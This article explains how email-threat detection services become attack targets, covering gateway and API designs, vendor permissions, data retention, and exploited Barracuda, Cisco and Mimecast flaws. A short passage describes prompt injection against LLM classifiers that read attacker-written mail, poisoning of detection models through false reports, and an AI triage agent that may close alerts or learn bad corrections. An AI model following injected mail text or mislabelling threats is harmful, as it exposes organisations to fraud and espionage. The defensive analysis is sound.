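# Email-threat detection services as targets: how the security product becomes an attack surface

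## What does an email-threat detection service see, and what can it do?

An email-threat detection service examines an organisation's email for phishing, fraud, malware and hijacked accounts. Phishing messages trick people into handing over passwords or other secrets, and malware is software that damages or takes over a computer. The services also look for business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates a trusted person or hijacks their account and asks for money or information, often without a malicious link or file. The FBI logged 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with about $3.05 billion in reported losses, according to The Hacker News.

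Cisco, Proofpoint, Mimecast, Check Point and Cloudflare sell such services, and Microsoft builds one into its own email hosting. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) estimated from public routing records that 75% of the organisations in its data had an outside filter in front of their mailboxes. A significant number of phishing emails still got past those filters, which helps explain why some customers run two services in sequence.

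An email-threat detection service reads private correspondence and opens files from strangers. Many services can also move or delete mail in every mailbox they protect. This makes the service itself worth attacking. It adds to the customer's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can send input or try to enter. How much it adds depends on its detection pipeline, the steps from receiving a message through parsing and scoring to a verdict and an action.

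An accounts clerk might receive an email that appears to come from a regular supplier. It has a PDF invoice attached, a link to a payment page, and a notice that the supplier's bank details have changed.

### The invoice in an email gateway

An email gateway is a detection service that mail passes through before reaching the mailbox. Cloudflare's *Understanding Email Security Deployments* describes the usual installation. The customer edits its MX record, the public entry that tells other mail servers where to deliver mail for a domain, so that it points to the gateway. The sender's server then delivers each message to the gateway first. Because the gateway receives the whole message before the mailbox does, it can hold, change or block the message without needing permission to access the mailbox.

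The first checks are on the sender's infrastructure. Microsoft's Defender for Office 365, which also filters mostly before delivery, blocks known bad internet addresses and domains. It then applies SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the standards a domain's owner uses to list its authorised mail servers, sign its messages and tell receivers to enforce both. These checks catch a crude forgery of the supplier's address, but the invoice passes if the fraudster has broken into the supplier's real account and sent it from there.

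The next component is the parser, the code that takes apart a message, archive or document so that other software can inspect it. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) describes a system with over 90 detectors, each of which receives the parsed email and its context. Its parser follows the published standards for email, but senders often don't, and nearly any kind of malformed header or HTML turns up in real traffic. The system generally treats a broken message as the recipient's mail program would. It also extracts text from images. If the parser couldn't process malformed mail, the system would miss attacks that the recipient could still read, so the parser must safely handle almost anything a stranger chooses to send.

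The service then examines the PDF and the link. Microsoft's filter scans attachments for known malware and identifies each file's type from its contents, whatever the file name. It then opens every attachment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where software can observe what the file does. It does the same with links that lead to files, and with other links if an earlier check raised suspicion. It also rewrites links so that the clerk's clicks go through Microsoft's servers, where it can check the destination again.

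Sender history matters more for this invoice, since the only thing wrong with the PDF may be a false account number. Microsoft's filter builds a graph of each user's usual correspondents and uses it to detect anyone impersonating them. This requires a lasting record of who writes to whom, which would also be useful to a fraudster.

Models then score the message. Most individual signals are weak. In the 2023 system, many detections also occur in harmless mail and count towards fraud only in combination. The service uses the result to reach a verdict. Cloudflare's gateway has six possible verdicts (malicious, suspicious, spoof, spam, bulk and clean) and writes the verdict into a header of each message it lets through, so that later systems can act on it. Depending on the customer's policy, the service delivers the invoice, adds a warning, diverts it to the junk folder or puts it in quarantine,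 a holding area outside the inbox. Releasing a quarantined message requires rights in the service's administration console, so anyone who takes over that console can deliver messages the filter stopped.

Vendors differ widely in what they keep after processing an email. Broadcom's *Does Email Security.cloud store emails during transit?* states that its cloud gateway keeps no message bodies or attachments after processing. It keeps logs for up to a year, which may include sender and recipient addresses and subject lines. Proofpoint's *Data Processing by Product* gives a limit of 30 days for data in its gateway product, Email Protection, and 18 months for what it calls threat analytics. Both documents are the vendors' own descriptions of their practice.

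Vendors also use some of a service's telemetry, meaning the messages, metadata, verdicts and user reports it collects while running, to retrain their detection models. Suppose the filter lets the invoice through and the clerk reports it. Agarwal (2024) describes Microsoft's process in *How your submissions to Defender for Office 365 are processed behind-the-scenes*. Software first checks whether the email was a training exercise and whether the customer's own settings overrode the filter, then scans it again. If the filter still misses it, automated and human graders examine the message, its links and its attachments. Microsoft uses their label for retraining, and may add the link or file to block lists for the whole service and remove matching messages from other mailboxes. A report can therefore expose an email's text to Microsoft's analysts, except for US government customers. Microsoft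 skips the rescan and the graders for them because their data may not leave the organisation's boundary.

Agarwal calls trusting every report a potential "critical security loophole". An attacker could build a good reputation for a domain, have its mail reported as clean, and then use it to attack many customers. This would be a form of data poisoning, in which an attacker changes what a model learns by planting examples or labels in its training data. Grading makes such an attack harder, though Agarwal acknowledges rare human errors.

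### The invoice in an API-integrated service

An API-integrated service is a cloud detection service that reads and moves mail inside Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace through their programming interfaces. The customer doesn't change its MX record, so mail reaches the inbox by the existing route before the service obtains a copy. Mimecast's *Email Security API Overview* also describes scanning after delivery, followed by automatic quarantine or an alert to an administrator.

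That order gives the clerk time to open the invoice before it is moved. Cloudflare says that under normal conditions it asks for a message to be moved less than two to three seconds after delivery. Neither Microsoft nor Google guarantees how soon the move will follow, and if the move fails, Cloudflare's service retries every five minutes. Microsoft also limits each program to 10,000 requests per mailbox in ten minutes and four at a time, and reaching either limit delays both reading and removal.

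An administrator grants the service application permissions, which belong to the program itself and work without a user being signed in. These permissions often cover every mailbox in the organisation. The service uses them with an access token, a digital credential that works for whoever holds it until it expires or an administrator revokes it. A thief with a copy of the token may therefore be able to read the clerk's mail without the clerk's password.

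Check Point's *Office 365 Mail* lists the permissions one such product requests. The product requires the right to read and write mail in all mailboxes so that it can fetch messages, study normal correspondence, and quarantine and restore mail. It also requests the right to send mail as any user, for cases in which it can't deliver a notification any other way. It reads login records and mailbox rules to find hijacked accounts, which it can block, and it can remove calendar entries that malicious emails have added. Each permission has a stated defensive purpose but isn't limited to that purpose. For example, a product that can remove a fake invoice from every inbox can also remove a genuine warning from the bank.

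Some products let customers use detection without removal. Cisco's *What access permissions does Secure Email Threat Defense request from Microsoft?* describes a read-only mode and a read-and-write mode, which also lets the service create quarantine folders and move or delete messages. In read-only mode, the service could still flag the invoice, but someone else would have to remove it. Cloudflare customers can make the same choice by leaving the removal policy off, or by sending the service copies of mail and withholding the mailbox permission.

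Cloudflare's service parses and scores the invoice much as the gateway does, and can then leave it in the inbox or move it to junk or trash. It can also delete the invoice, either so that the user can restore it or so that only an administrator can. It can't add a warning to the subject line or rewrite the link because, according to Cloudflare, Microsoft and Google don't allow changes to a delivered message. Check Point, however, lists modifying emails after delivery among the uses of its write permission. The two vendors may mean different things by modification, so a buyer would do well to ask them.

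An API-integrated service can see mail between colleagues, which a gateway usually misses because that mail never passes the MX record. Proofpoint's *Data Privacy Information Sheet* for its API product covers internal as well as inbound mail, including content and attachments. Access to internal mail helps if a fraudster has taken over a colleague's account and forwards the invoice from there, but it also gives the vendor the organisation's private conversations.

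Proofpoint also keeps data from its API product far longer than data from its gateway, probably because a product that compares new mail with past behaviour has more use for history. For the API product, it keeps full message bodies for six months where applicable, and data such as names and subject lines for the length of the contract plus 35 days. Check Point's *Customizing Retention Period of Emails* gives default periods of 14 days for the original of a clean email, including attachments, and 180 days for a quarantined one. During that time, a console user can restore a quarantined email, read its raw text or download it, according to Check Point's *Appendix G*.

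Abnormal, another vendor of API-integrated services, has a feature that catches email addressed to the wrong person. The feature no longer stores the bodies of those messages, and instead fetches the text from Microsoft when an authorised user opens the case. A thief who copied Abnormal's database would therefore find less to read. But the service still needs permission to fetch the text, so a thief who had its access token might be able to read as much as before.

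### The kinds of AI involved

"AI" covers several techniques in these products, and they read different amounts of mail.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples to sort messages into categories, using features such as headers, links and wording. Vendors have used them for years. Proofpoint's *Our Promise on AI Model Training and Data Usage* states that the company trains classifiers and other models that don't generate text on confirmed malicious messages and aggregated data about senders and campaigns, but trains no generative language model on customer data. If the clerk's report leads Proofpoint to confirm the invoice as malicious, the message itself may become training material.

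Models of normal correspondence learn whom each person writes to and how, and they flag departures from that pattern. A general classifier might not flag a supplier's new bank details, but a model that has two years of the supplier's invoices to compare against can flag the unfamiliar address they came from. These models need continuing access to ordinary, harmless mail, or at least to its metadata, which is a large part of the case for giving a vendor access to every mailbox.

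Language models analyze the text of a message. Microsoft combines large and small language models with other machine learning to infer the intent behind a threat, using classes such as "invoice fraud". Cisco (2024) uses a large language model to improve its classification of business email compromise. In Cisco's diagram, the model receives a prompt along with the suspicious message's content, its headers and information from the detectors, and its answer leads to the final classification. Part of what the model reads was therefore written by the attacker. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the material a language model reads that is meant to be followed as an instruction.

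Outsiders can't easily judge how well the language models work. Cohen (2025), in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish*, claims over 99.99% accuracy for one of them and a million blocked phishing emails a day. Cohen describes no test and gives no rate of missed attacks, so customers can't tell from the accuracy figure how much phishing still reaches them.

Language models also now do some of the work that follows a user's report. Microsoft's triage agent, now called the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended to other alerts, analyses the text of a reported email, opens its files and links in isolation and looks at screenshots. It closes the alert itself if it classifies the clerk's report as a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for a human analyst if it classifies the invoice as malicious. Its listed permissions let it read email and manage alerts, but not move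 or delete mail. If it wrongly closes an alert, though, an analyst might never look at the invoice. Analysts can correct the agent in plain language, and it may store the correction as a lesson for similar cases, so a bad correction could affect how it handles later emails.

### What an attacker may want

An attacker doesn't need to control the whole service. A fraudster who wants the clerk to pay one invoice may only need the filter to misclassify one message. A spy may prefer a filter that works perfectly and keeps a copy of every message.

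| Attacker's goal | Part of the pipeline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Stored messages, quarantine, access tokens | Contracts, invoices and private correspondence |
| Blind the filter | Parser, models, training labels, allow lists | Malicious mail receives a clean verdict |
| Enter the customer's network | Parser and attachment checks on a gateway at the customer's site | Control of a machine inside the network |
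| Delete or release messages | Quarantine console, permission to write to mailboxes | Warnings disappear or blocked mail arrives |
| Learn how detection works | Verdicts, message headers, stored telemetry | Messages that pass, or a copy of the model |

Achieving one of these goals can help an attacker achieve another. A fraudster can use old invoices in a vendor's storage to learn which supplier to imitate, how much to ask for and what tone to use. Knowing the filter's verdicts also helps, and a fraudster who controls any mailbox behind the same filter can learn them by sending it test messages and seeing which ones arrive. An attacker who collects enough of a model's outputs can attempt model extraction, which means building a working copy of the model, and then test messages on the copy unobserved.

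Strangers can reach a detection service more easily than much of the other business software that holds sensitive data or broad permissions. A company can hide its payroll system behind a login, but its mail filter has to accept messages from people the company has never dealt with. The sender needs no account and no help from the recipient. To find out what attachments do, the service also has to open the unexpected ones that staff are taught to avoid. If the code that opens them has a flaw, a sender can attack the scanner through an email before anyone reads it. The worst flaws give the attacker root, the highest level of control over a machine's operating system. A flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available is called a zero-day. In September and October 2026, The Hacker News reported that attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco's gateway that a crafted email could trigger.

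Sandboxes and other forms of isolation help contain this risk, and a cloud service can keep the machine that opens attachments away from the customer's network. But moving the work to a vendor's cloud concentrates the risk there. Each customer of a shared cloud service has a tenant, a separate space for its own data and settings, but the vendor's staff, software and models may serve all of them. Customers benefit from this sharing because when Microsoft's filter finds a malicious attachment at one organisation, it blocks the file across Office 365. A wrong "clean" label can spread the same way, and an intruder who breaches the separation between tenants could reach the mail of otherwise unrelated organisations.

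## How can attackers take over the machine that scans the mail?

An email gateway is a computer that runs a mail server, parsers and a web interface. Attackers have taken over gateways by sending a message that the scanning software mishandles, so that their commands run on the machine. They have also taken them over through the web pages where administrators change settings or users release quarantined messages. A company can hide those pages from the internet, but the port that accepts mail has to stay open.

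The cases below concern Barracuda and Cisco. Both sell gateways as appliances, which are physical or virtual machines that come with the vendor's software installed and often sit on the customer's own network.

### A file name that ran as a command

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway unpacked attachments to check their contents. These included tar archives, which bundle several files into one and keep their names. In *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868)*, Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) traced a series of break-ins to one line of code that handled those file names. They worked for Mandiant, a security firm Barracuda had hired. CVE-2023-2868 is the flaw's public identifier.

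The faulty line inserted the names of the archived files into an operating system command without removing characters that have a special meaning in commands. A sender could therefore choose a file name that the operating system would run as a further command. This type of flaw is called command injection.

To use it, the attacker attached a tar archive to an email. The archives that Mandiant recovered each held five files of random strings, and only the first file's name, which contained a command, mattered. When the gateway unpacked the archive, it ran the command with the gateway software's own privileges, without the recipient having to open anything. The command opened an encrypted connection from the gateway to the attacker's server that let the attacker type more commands and download backdoors, programs that preserve an intruder's access.

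Mandiant calls the intruders UNC4841 and has high confidence that they were spying for China. Their emails had generic text, poor grammar and sometimes unfilled placeholders. Larsen and colleagues think the group wanted spam filters to flag the messages, or analysts to dismiss them as junk. A spam verdict evidently gave little protection, since the gateway could run the command while inspecting the message. Later emails gave the archive a .jpg or .dat extension, and the attack still worked, apparently because the gateway recognised the archive by its contents, which is normally a good way to catch disguised malware.

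### What the intruders took, and why patching wasn't enough

On a limited number of gateways, UNC4841 searched the temporarily stored messages for mail involving particular people or organisations, then compressed the results and sent them to its own servers. Its targets included academics in Taiwan and Hong Kong, officials in Southeast Asia and the foreign ministries of the regional bloc ASEAN. It also searched for the accounts of people working for one government while that government was in high-level meetings with other countries.

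The intruders also copied certificates that customers had uploaded to the gateway. Servers use these certificates to prove their identity. In a few cases, the intruders explored the network behind the machine. In one, they scanned more than 50 sections of the victim's network over nine days. They used some captured gateways to send mail to others, and some attack emails carried addresses belonging to an organisation that had itself been compromised.

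Almost a third of the affected organisations Mandiant identified were government agencies. According to Duo's *Barracuda ESG Flaw Exploited by ‘Aggressive’ China-Linked Actor*, Mandiant called the Barracuda attacks the broadest known espionage campaign by a China-linked group since the mass attacks on Microsoft Exchange in 2021.

The first known attack emails date from October 10, 2022. Barracuda discovered the activity more than seven months later, on May 19, 2023, and began releasing patches on May 21. The patches were meant to close the hole and remove the intruders, but UNC4841 had several ways to stay. It had set up hourly and daily jobs that reconnected to its servers, and altered a start-up script so that its main backdoor ran whenever the machine restarted. On some machines it installed a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's activity from the operating system's own tools. It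 had also altered some of Barracuda's mail-processing modules so that an email with a particular marker would trigger its code, which let the group contact those gateways by email even after a patch fixed the tar flaw.

UNC4841 quickly changed its malware on May 21 and 22 to prevent the patches from working. From May 22 to 24, it ran an intense series of operations against victims in at least 16 countries.

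Barracuda then told customers with compromised appliances to replace them, first on May 31 and again on June 6. Mandiant gave the same advice regardless of which patches the customer had installed. The FBI also recommended replacement, according to Tenable's *CVE-2023-2868*.

Rapid7 (2023), a security company, inferred from Barracuda's new advice to replace the device that the malware might survive even a complete wipe. Mandiant's later analysis doesn't settle whether it could. It describes malware hidden in scripts, altered modules and a component of the operating system's kernel, all of which a complete wipe should normally remove. Barracuda may have preferred replacement because it was the surest option.

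Replacing a compromised gateway doesn't undo the theft of anything it held. *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, includes a separate warning for customers who had managed the appliance with privileged credentials from their wider organisation. An intruder who captures such a login may be able to use it on other systems long after the gateway is gone.

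### Cisco's message flaws of 2026

On September 14, 2026, Cisco (2026) disclosed a similar mistake in its Secure Email Gateway. The parser didn't validate messages properly, so an attacker could send an email containing statements in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, and the database would execute them. This attack, called SQL injection, could lead to commands running with root privileges. The flaw, CVE-2026-76461, scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

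According to *Cisco Fixes Secure Email Gateway SQL Injection* (gHale, 2026), the flaw affected physical and virtual gateways in every configuration, and Cisco offered a software update but no workaround.

Attackers had used the flaw before Cisco published the fix. Kapko (2026), in *Cisco warns customers of actively exploited zero-day in email gateways*, reported that Cisco didn't say how many victims there were or describe the attacks. Spencer McIntyre of the security company VulnCheck told Kapko that an intruder could keep access to the gateway and monitor communications, a common aim of state-sponsored spies.

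Sources disagree about when Cisco first learned of the attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Cisco patches actively exploited email gateway zero-day (CVE-2026-76461)*, gives September 2025, which would mean Cisco left customers exposed for a year. JPCERT/CC, Japan's national incident-response centre, gives September 2026 in *Cisco Secure Email GatewayにおけるSQLインジェクションの脆弱性（CVE-2026-76461）に関する注意喚起* (2026). The later date is more plausible, since Kapko reports that Cisco learned of the exploitation "in September" without suggesting a year's delay.

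A month later, on October 14, Cisco (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-76519, a flaw in the gateway's attachment handling that let a crafted attachment write files outside their intended folder (path traversal). A program that can write files anywhere can replace those the operating system trusts, and Cisco warned that attackers could then run commands as root.

The gateway was vulnerable only if it had an outdated version of a component called Content Scanner Tools and the customer had switched on the File Reputation service and assigned it to a mail policy. File Reputation is part of Cisco's Advanced Malware Protection, and checks whether an attached file is already known to be dangerous. Turning on this extra malware check therefore exposed customers with the outdated component to the attack.

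Other inspection features have created similar exposure. In July 2024, AppSecure (2024) reported on an earlier Cisco flaw, CVE-2024-20401, that allowed a crafted attachment to overwrite files. The flaw could be exploited only if file analysis and content filters were on. According to Vulners, a database of software flaws, an attacker could use it to add users with root privileges. In September 2026, SecurityWeek reported flaws that could reveal the text of encrypted mail on Cisco gateways configured to use S/MIME, a standard for encrypting and signing email. Cisco knew of no attacks using those flaws.

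This isn't a good reason to turn off a gateway's malware checks, because dangerous attachments arrive routinely and attacks on the scanner are only occasional. But a customer could reasonably turn off features that no mail policy depends on, since each feature that opens or decodes a message runs more code on input that an attacker may have written.

### Breaking in through the quarantine or login page

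A flaw in Cisco's Spam Quarantine feature, CVE-2025-20393, let attackers run commands as root on the Secure Email Gateway and on Secure Email and Web Manager, a companion management appliance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cisco security advisory (AV25-848)* (2025) lists as affected all versions with Spam Quarantine switched on and exposed to the internet.

Attackers began exploiting the flaw in late November 2025. Cisco learned of the campaign on December 10, according to the copy of its advisory in GCVE's *Reports About Cyberattacks Against Cisco Secure Email Gateway*, and found that the attackers had set up a way to keep control of the machines. Cisco disclosed the campaign on December 17 but had no patch until January 15, 2026. For those four weeks, customers could only restrict access to the appliances, look for intruders and rebuild the machines on which they found them.

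Wiz's *China-nexus Campaign Exploits CVE-2025-20393 in Cisco Email Security Devices* (2025) attributes the campaign to the group UAT-9686 and lists data theft as its result. Zorz notes that the attackers planted backdoors and then used tools to delete log entries. JPCERT/CC confirmed break-ins in Japan that used the same flaw.

Barracuda's login code contained a different kind of mistake. Kheirkhah (2026), in *Barracuda Networks is your new best friend*, compared the gateway's software before and after a fix available by early November 2026. When a password change failed, the old code recorded the error but kept processing the request. The web interface could then run functions meant only for logged-in users, including one that restored a configuration file. The new code sends the error and stops.

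That flaw, CVE-2026-116606, let an attacker bypass the login. A second one, CVE-2026-111560, allowed command injection. An attacker without a password could combine them to gain root. The command-injection flaw also affected five other Barracuda products, including the Message Archiver, so a customer who updated only the gateway might have left the same weakness on another machine.

Kheirkhah works for watchTowr, which sells tests for weaknesses of this kind, but attackers can compare versions the same way. Once a vendor releases a patch, anyone with both versions can study what changed and work out how to attack customers who haven't installed it.

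### How much time attackers had

The dates below show how long each flaw was open to attack. For some Cisco flaws, the public record shows only when the company knew of exploitation, which may have started earlier.

| Flaw | Way in | First known exploitation | Public disclosure | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda CVE-2023-2868 | Attachment | October 10, 2022 | May 23, 2023 | Patches from May 21, 2023; advice to replace compromised devices by May 31 |
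| Cisco CVE-2025-20393 | Quarantine page | Late November 2025 | December 17, 2025 | January 15, 2026 |
| Cisco CVE-2026-76461 | Email message | By September 2026 | September 14, 2026 | September 14, 2026 |
| Cisco CVE-2026-76519 | Attachment | By October 2026 | October 14, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |
| Barracuda CVE-2026-116606 and CVE-2026-111560 | Web interface | Unknown | By November 5, 2026 | By November 5, 2026 |

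In the first four cases, attackers appear to have struck before a fix was released. The evidence for the October 2026 flaw is that Cisco, in the first version of its advisory, already mentioned contacting cloud customers after detecting malicious activity on their devices. So even a customer who installed every patch on the day of release could have been a victim.

Quick patching still protects against later attackers. CISA added each of the two 2026 Cisco message flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on the day Cisco disclosed it. It set a three-day deadline for action, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-76461* (2026) and *CVE-2026-76519* (2026). By October 19, a researcher had announced that attack modules for both flaws were awaiting release in Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing and exploiting software. Once the modules were released, an attacker would no longer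 need the skill to write an exploit.

### Safer code and isolated parsers

Barracuda's tar flaw and Cisco's two message flaws all arose because the software used text chosen by the sender as an instruction or a file location. Programmers have standard ways to prevent this. They can pass a file name to another program as a separate value instead of building a command around it. They can write database queries with fixed wording and marked places for values, so that the database never reads a value as SQL. And when a gateway unpacks an attachment, it can save the contents under names it generates itself. These methods work well, but the vendor has to use them everywhere that text from a message reaches a command, a query or a file path, because one omission can be enough for an attacker.

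Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is meant to use, a common flaw in older code that decodes images, documents and archives. Vendors have good reason to use them for parsers, but they wouldn't have prevented the command injection, SQL injection, path traversal or faulty login described above. Barracuda's vulnerable tar code was written in Perl, which already manages memory automatically. It is less clear whether a memory-safe language would have prevented Cisco's quarantine flaw, because the company classes it only as improper input validation, which can include memory errors.

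Isolating the parser limits what an attacker gains from a flaw that nobody has found yet. The vendor runs the parser as a separate process with few rights, so it can't open network connections or read other stored mail. The process receives one message and returns its findings in a fixed format. The gateway then discards the process and starts a new one for the next message.

Isolating the attachment code would probably have stopped the Barracuda attack as UNC4841 carried it out. The command hidden in the file name had to connect to an outside server, and the intruders then had to download their backdoors. An isolated process could have done neither, and it would have held no certificates or other people's mail to steal. The attacker would have needed another flaw to escape from it. Isolation could also have contained Cisco's October flaw if the attachment code could write only to a temporary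 area that the gateway later erased.

Isolating the parser would have helped less against Cisco's SQL injection. A parser has to pass its results on, and if they include text from the email, hostile SQL can leave the isolated process with them. The gateway also needs to treat those results as untrusted and give its database account few rights. Cisco describes SQL statements leading to root commands, which suggests that the database, or something it could control, had more power than it needed to process mail.

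These judgements rest on published descriptions, and the internal design of either product could change them. Isolating the parser by starting a new process for each message also uses computing power and may delay mail. An attacker who takes over an isolated parser can still make it mark their own message as harmless. That is a serious failure, but it exposes much less than control of the gateway.

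### Closed pages and restricted networks

Outside attackers couldn't have used CVE-2025-20393 directly against a gateway whose quarantine page wasn't reachable from the internet. Blocking that access is simple but inconvenient, because employees may then have to connect to the company's private network to release their own quarantined mail. Restricting the web interface would also have kept most outsiders away from Barracuda's faulty login code in 2026.

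Cisco advises putting mail and management on separate network interfaces, disabling unnecessary services and sending logs to another server, advice that GCVE reproduces. An intruder who has compromised an employee's computer may still reach an internal management page, so the page also needs a strong login and prompt patches. None of these measures would have blocked the Barracuda tar attack or attacks using Cisco's message flaws, because those arrived through the port that has to stay open for mail.

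Network segmentation limits which systems an attacker can reach from a captured gateway. The customer places the gateway in its own section of the network and lets it contact only the systems it needs, such as the internal mail server and the vendor's update servers. With these limits, UNC4841's scan of more than 50 network sections would have found far less. Segmentation doesn't protect the mail itself, though, because the gateway has to receive the mail to scan it.

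Restrictions on outgoing traffic are harder to get right. After its earliest attacks, UNC4841 communicated almost entirely through ports 443 and 25, the usual ports for encrypted web traffic and for mail. Its servers also presented the default certificates from Barracuda appliances, probably to look like Barracuda's own systems. A rule that allows those ports to any destination would have let the connections through. A list of approved destinations is stronger, but a gateway that also sends the company's outgoing mail must reach mail servers anywhere. The customer could send outgoing mail from a separate machine, but would then have another system to maintain.

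### Rebuilding after a compromise

Once an attacker has had root, the gateway can't provide reliable evidence about itself. In its October advisory, Cisco tells administrators to check the result of a security scan that the gateway runs on itself. The scan can report a suspected compromise, no indicator of compromise, or a failure to finish. A report of compromise calls for action, but a clean result is weak evidence that the gateway is safe, since Cisco warns that an intruder with root may have removed the traces. UNC4841's rootkit could likewise hide the group's backdoor from an administrator who listed the running programs.

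Records from elsewhere on the network are more trustworthy than the gateway's own. Zorz reports that Cisco advises customers to check firewall logs for unexpected uploads from the gateway and for downloads from malicious addresses. This works only if the customer was keeping those logs before the attack.

According to BeyondMachines, a security news service, rebuilding the appliance was the only way to remove the attackers' foothold after a confirmed break-in through the quarantine flaw. Rebuilding destroys evidence, so the customer should first copy the disk for investigators, then install clean software from the vendor or replace the machine. When restoring settings, the customer should use a backup from before the break-in or check the settings carefully, since an intruder may have changed them.

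Larsen and colleagues also advise customers to revoke and replace every password and certificate that was on the gateway, then watch for attempts to use the old ones. During the rebuild, the company loses its usual filter. If it has a spare gateway or a second service, it can redirect its mail there. Otherwise, it has to choose between delaying mail and delivering it with weaker checks, a choice that is easier to make before an emergency.

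### Can vendors find the flaws first?

Vendors can search their own code for vulnerabilities automatically, using fuzzing or static analysis. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs and checking for crashes or other failures. It works well on parsers, but a successful SQL injection may not crash anything, so the tester also has to monitor the database and the operating system. Static analysis examines code without running it, and can trace text from an incoming message to a dangerous command. It might have flagged Barracuda's tar code, which inserted the file name directly into a command.

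In *Cisco Updates Secure Email Gateway, Secure Email and Web Manager*, gHale (2026) reports that Cisco released fixes in September 2026 for flaws it had found through internal testing. Cisco grouped the flaws under five identifiers, one for each type of weakness, including path traversal, injection and faulty access control. Four of the five had a severity score of 9.8. The testing was worthwhile, but it also showed how many serious problems had remained in a product that many organisations already relied on.

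The search came too late for at least one flaw, which attackers were already using. Customers still faced the October emergency over attachments despite the September release. Publishing fixes also gives attackers something to study. One of the Metasploit modules announced in October was for an injection flaw, CVE-2026-76443, that Cisco had disclosed in the September release.

Customers also had to choose the right update. Those on version 16.0 could install a release that fixed the SQL injection in email parsing, but the wider set of fixes required moving to another version. A customer who installed the smaller update could have believed the gateway was secure when it still had several critical flaws. Automatic updates reduce this confusion, although a faulty or malicious update can also do damage.

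### Does cloud delivery remove the problem?

Cloud delivery removes some of this risk. Barracuda's tar flaw affected only appliances, and Cisco says its Secure Email Cloud wasn't vulnerable to the quarantine flaw. But CVE-2026-76461 affected both Cisco's cloud gateways and on-premises machines. Cisco found signs of possible compromise on some cloud devices and contacted the customers concerned.

Cloud customers had two advantages. Cisco upgraded all its cloud devices itself, so customers didn't have to find and install the right version. An intruder on a cloud gateway was also less likely to reach the customer's internal systems. McIntyre told Kapko that the attack would be worse for organisations that ran the appliance on their own premises, where the attacker could move further into the network. Neither advantage protects the mail passing through the gateway, which may be what a spy wants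 most.

Cloud customers also depend more on the vendor to tell them what happened. A company with its own appliance can copy the disk, hire investigators and examine its firewall records, while a cloud customer may have to rely on the vendor for both the evidence and the conclusions drawn from it. In the October case, Cisco acknowledged that cloud administrators without command-line access might not be able to check for signs of compromise themselves.

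How far a break-in can spread depends on how the vendor runs the service. Cisco refers to customers who "own" cloud devices, which suggests that each customer has separate gateways. If a vendor parses many customers' mail on the same machines, a flaw in one parser could expose all of those customers unless each message is well isolated. An API-integrated service has another reason to isolate its parsers. If the machine that opens attachments can also use the service's access tokens, one hostile file might give an attacker access to every mailbox those tokens cover. An attacker who stole the vendor's own credentials could reach the same mailboxes without any flaw in the parser.

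The public record of flaws probably makes cloud services look safer, compared with appliances, than they are. A vendor has to announce a flaw in an appliance because customers need to install the fix, but it can often repair its cloud service without telling anyone. A lack of published parser flaws is therefore weak evidence that a cloud service has none.

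## What happens when the vendor itself is breached?

An attacker who breaks into a vendor may be able to read its customers' mail without sending any of them a malicious message. If the service connects to mailboxes through an API, the attacker needs the credential the vendor uses to obtain access tokens.

### How a vendor gets standing access to mail

Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace handle this in broadly similar ways. In Microsoft's system, the vendor registers its program, and Microsoft gives the program an identifying number. The program can then prove its identity with a client secret, which is in effect a long password, or with a certificate. With a certificate, the vendor keeps a private key that can produce digital signatures, and Microsoft holds a matching public key that can only check them.

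One of the customer's administrators then signs in, usually with a password and a second factor such as a code from a phone. Microsoft shows the permissions the program requests. If the administrator consents, Microsoft records in the customer's tenant that the program may use them. The vendor never sees the administrator's password.

From then on, the vendor's servers act alone. To read mail, a server sends Microsoft the program's number, the customer's tenant number, and either the secret or a short statement signed with the private key. Microsoft checks these and returns an access token, which usually lasts about an hour. The server attaches the token to each request it sends to the mailbox interface, such as a request for the newest message in the accounts clerk's inbox. If the token is genuine, current and valid for that action, Microsoft returns the message. When the token is about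 to expire, the server requests another.

The vendor's program connects to Microsoft with the vendor's own credential, so Microsoft doesn't ask for an employee's password or second factor. It wouldn't ask a thief who had that credential for them either. Changing every password in the company wouldn't keep the thief out, because the program never used them.

One stolen credential can also give access to many customers' tenants. Tenant IDs aren't secret, so a thief with the vendor's private key could request a token for each organisation that approved the program.

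Other integrations depend on a single user's approval. The vendor then receives a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that its software exchanges for new access tokens. A refresh token normally gives access only to what that user can reach, but a vendor may store thousands of them together.

| Stolen credential | What it opens | What stops the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | The data it covers, usually for about an hour | Expiry, or sometimes earlier revocation |
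| Refresh token | New access tokens for one user's data, though the thief may also need the program's secret | Revoking the refresh token |
| Client secret or private key | New access tokens for every customer that approved the program | Cancelling the credential, or disabling the program in each tenant |

### The Mimecast certificate

In January 2021, Microsoft told Mimecast that intruders were using one of Mimecast's certificates. Customers relied on the certificate to connect three Mimecast products to their Microsoft 365 mailboxes through Exchange Web Services. One product backed up and restored mailboxes, another monitored mail flow for disruption, and the third, Internal Email Protect, scanned mail between colleagues.

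Mimecast (2021) disclosed the theft on January 12. About 10% of its customers used the connection, and the company saw signs that the intruders had targeted the tenants of a "low single digit number" of them. In its final report on March 16, Mimecast (2021) added that Microsoft had found that the intruders used the certificate to connect to those tenants from internet addresses that didn't belong to Mimecast. The intruders probably chose to target only a few customers, since many more had approved the same connection.

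The intruders had entered Mimecast through another supplier, SolarWinds. They had hidden a backdoor called SUNBURST in Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring program, and Mimecast ran the altered version. They moved from there to a few Windows servers in part of Mimecast's production environment, where they obtained certificates and details of customers' server connections.

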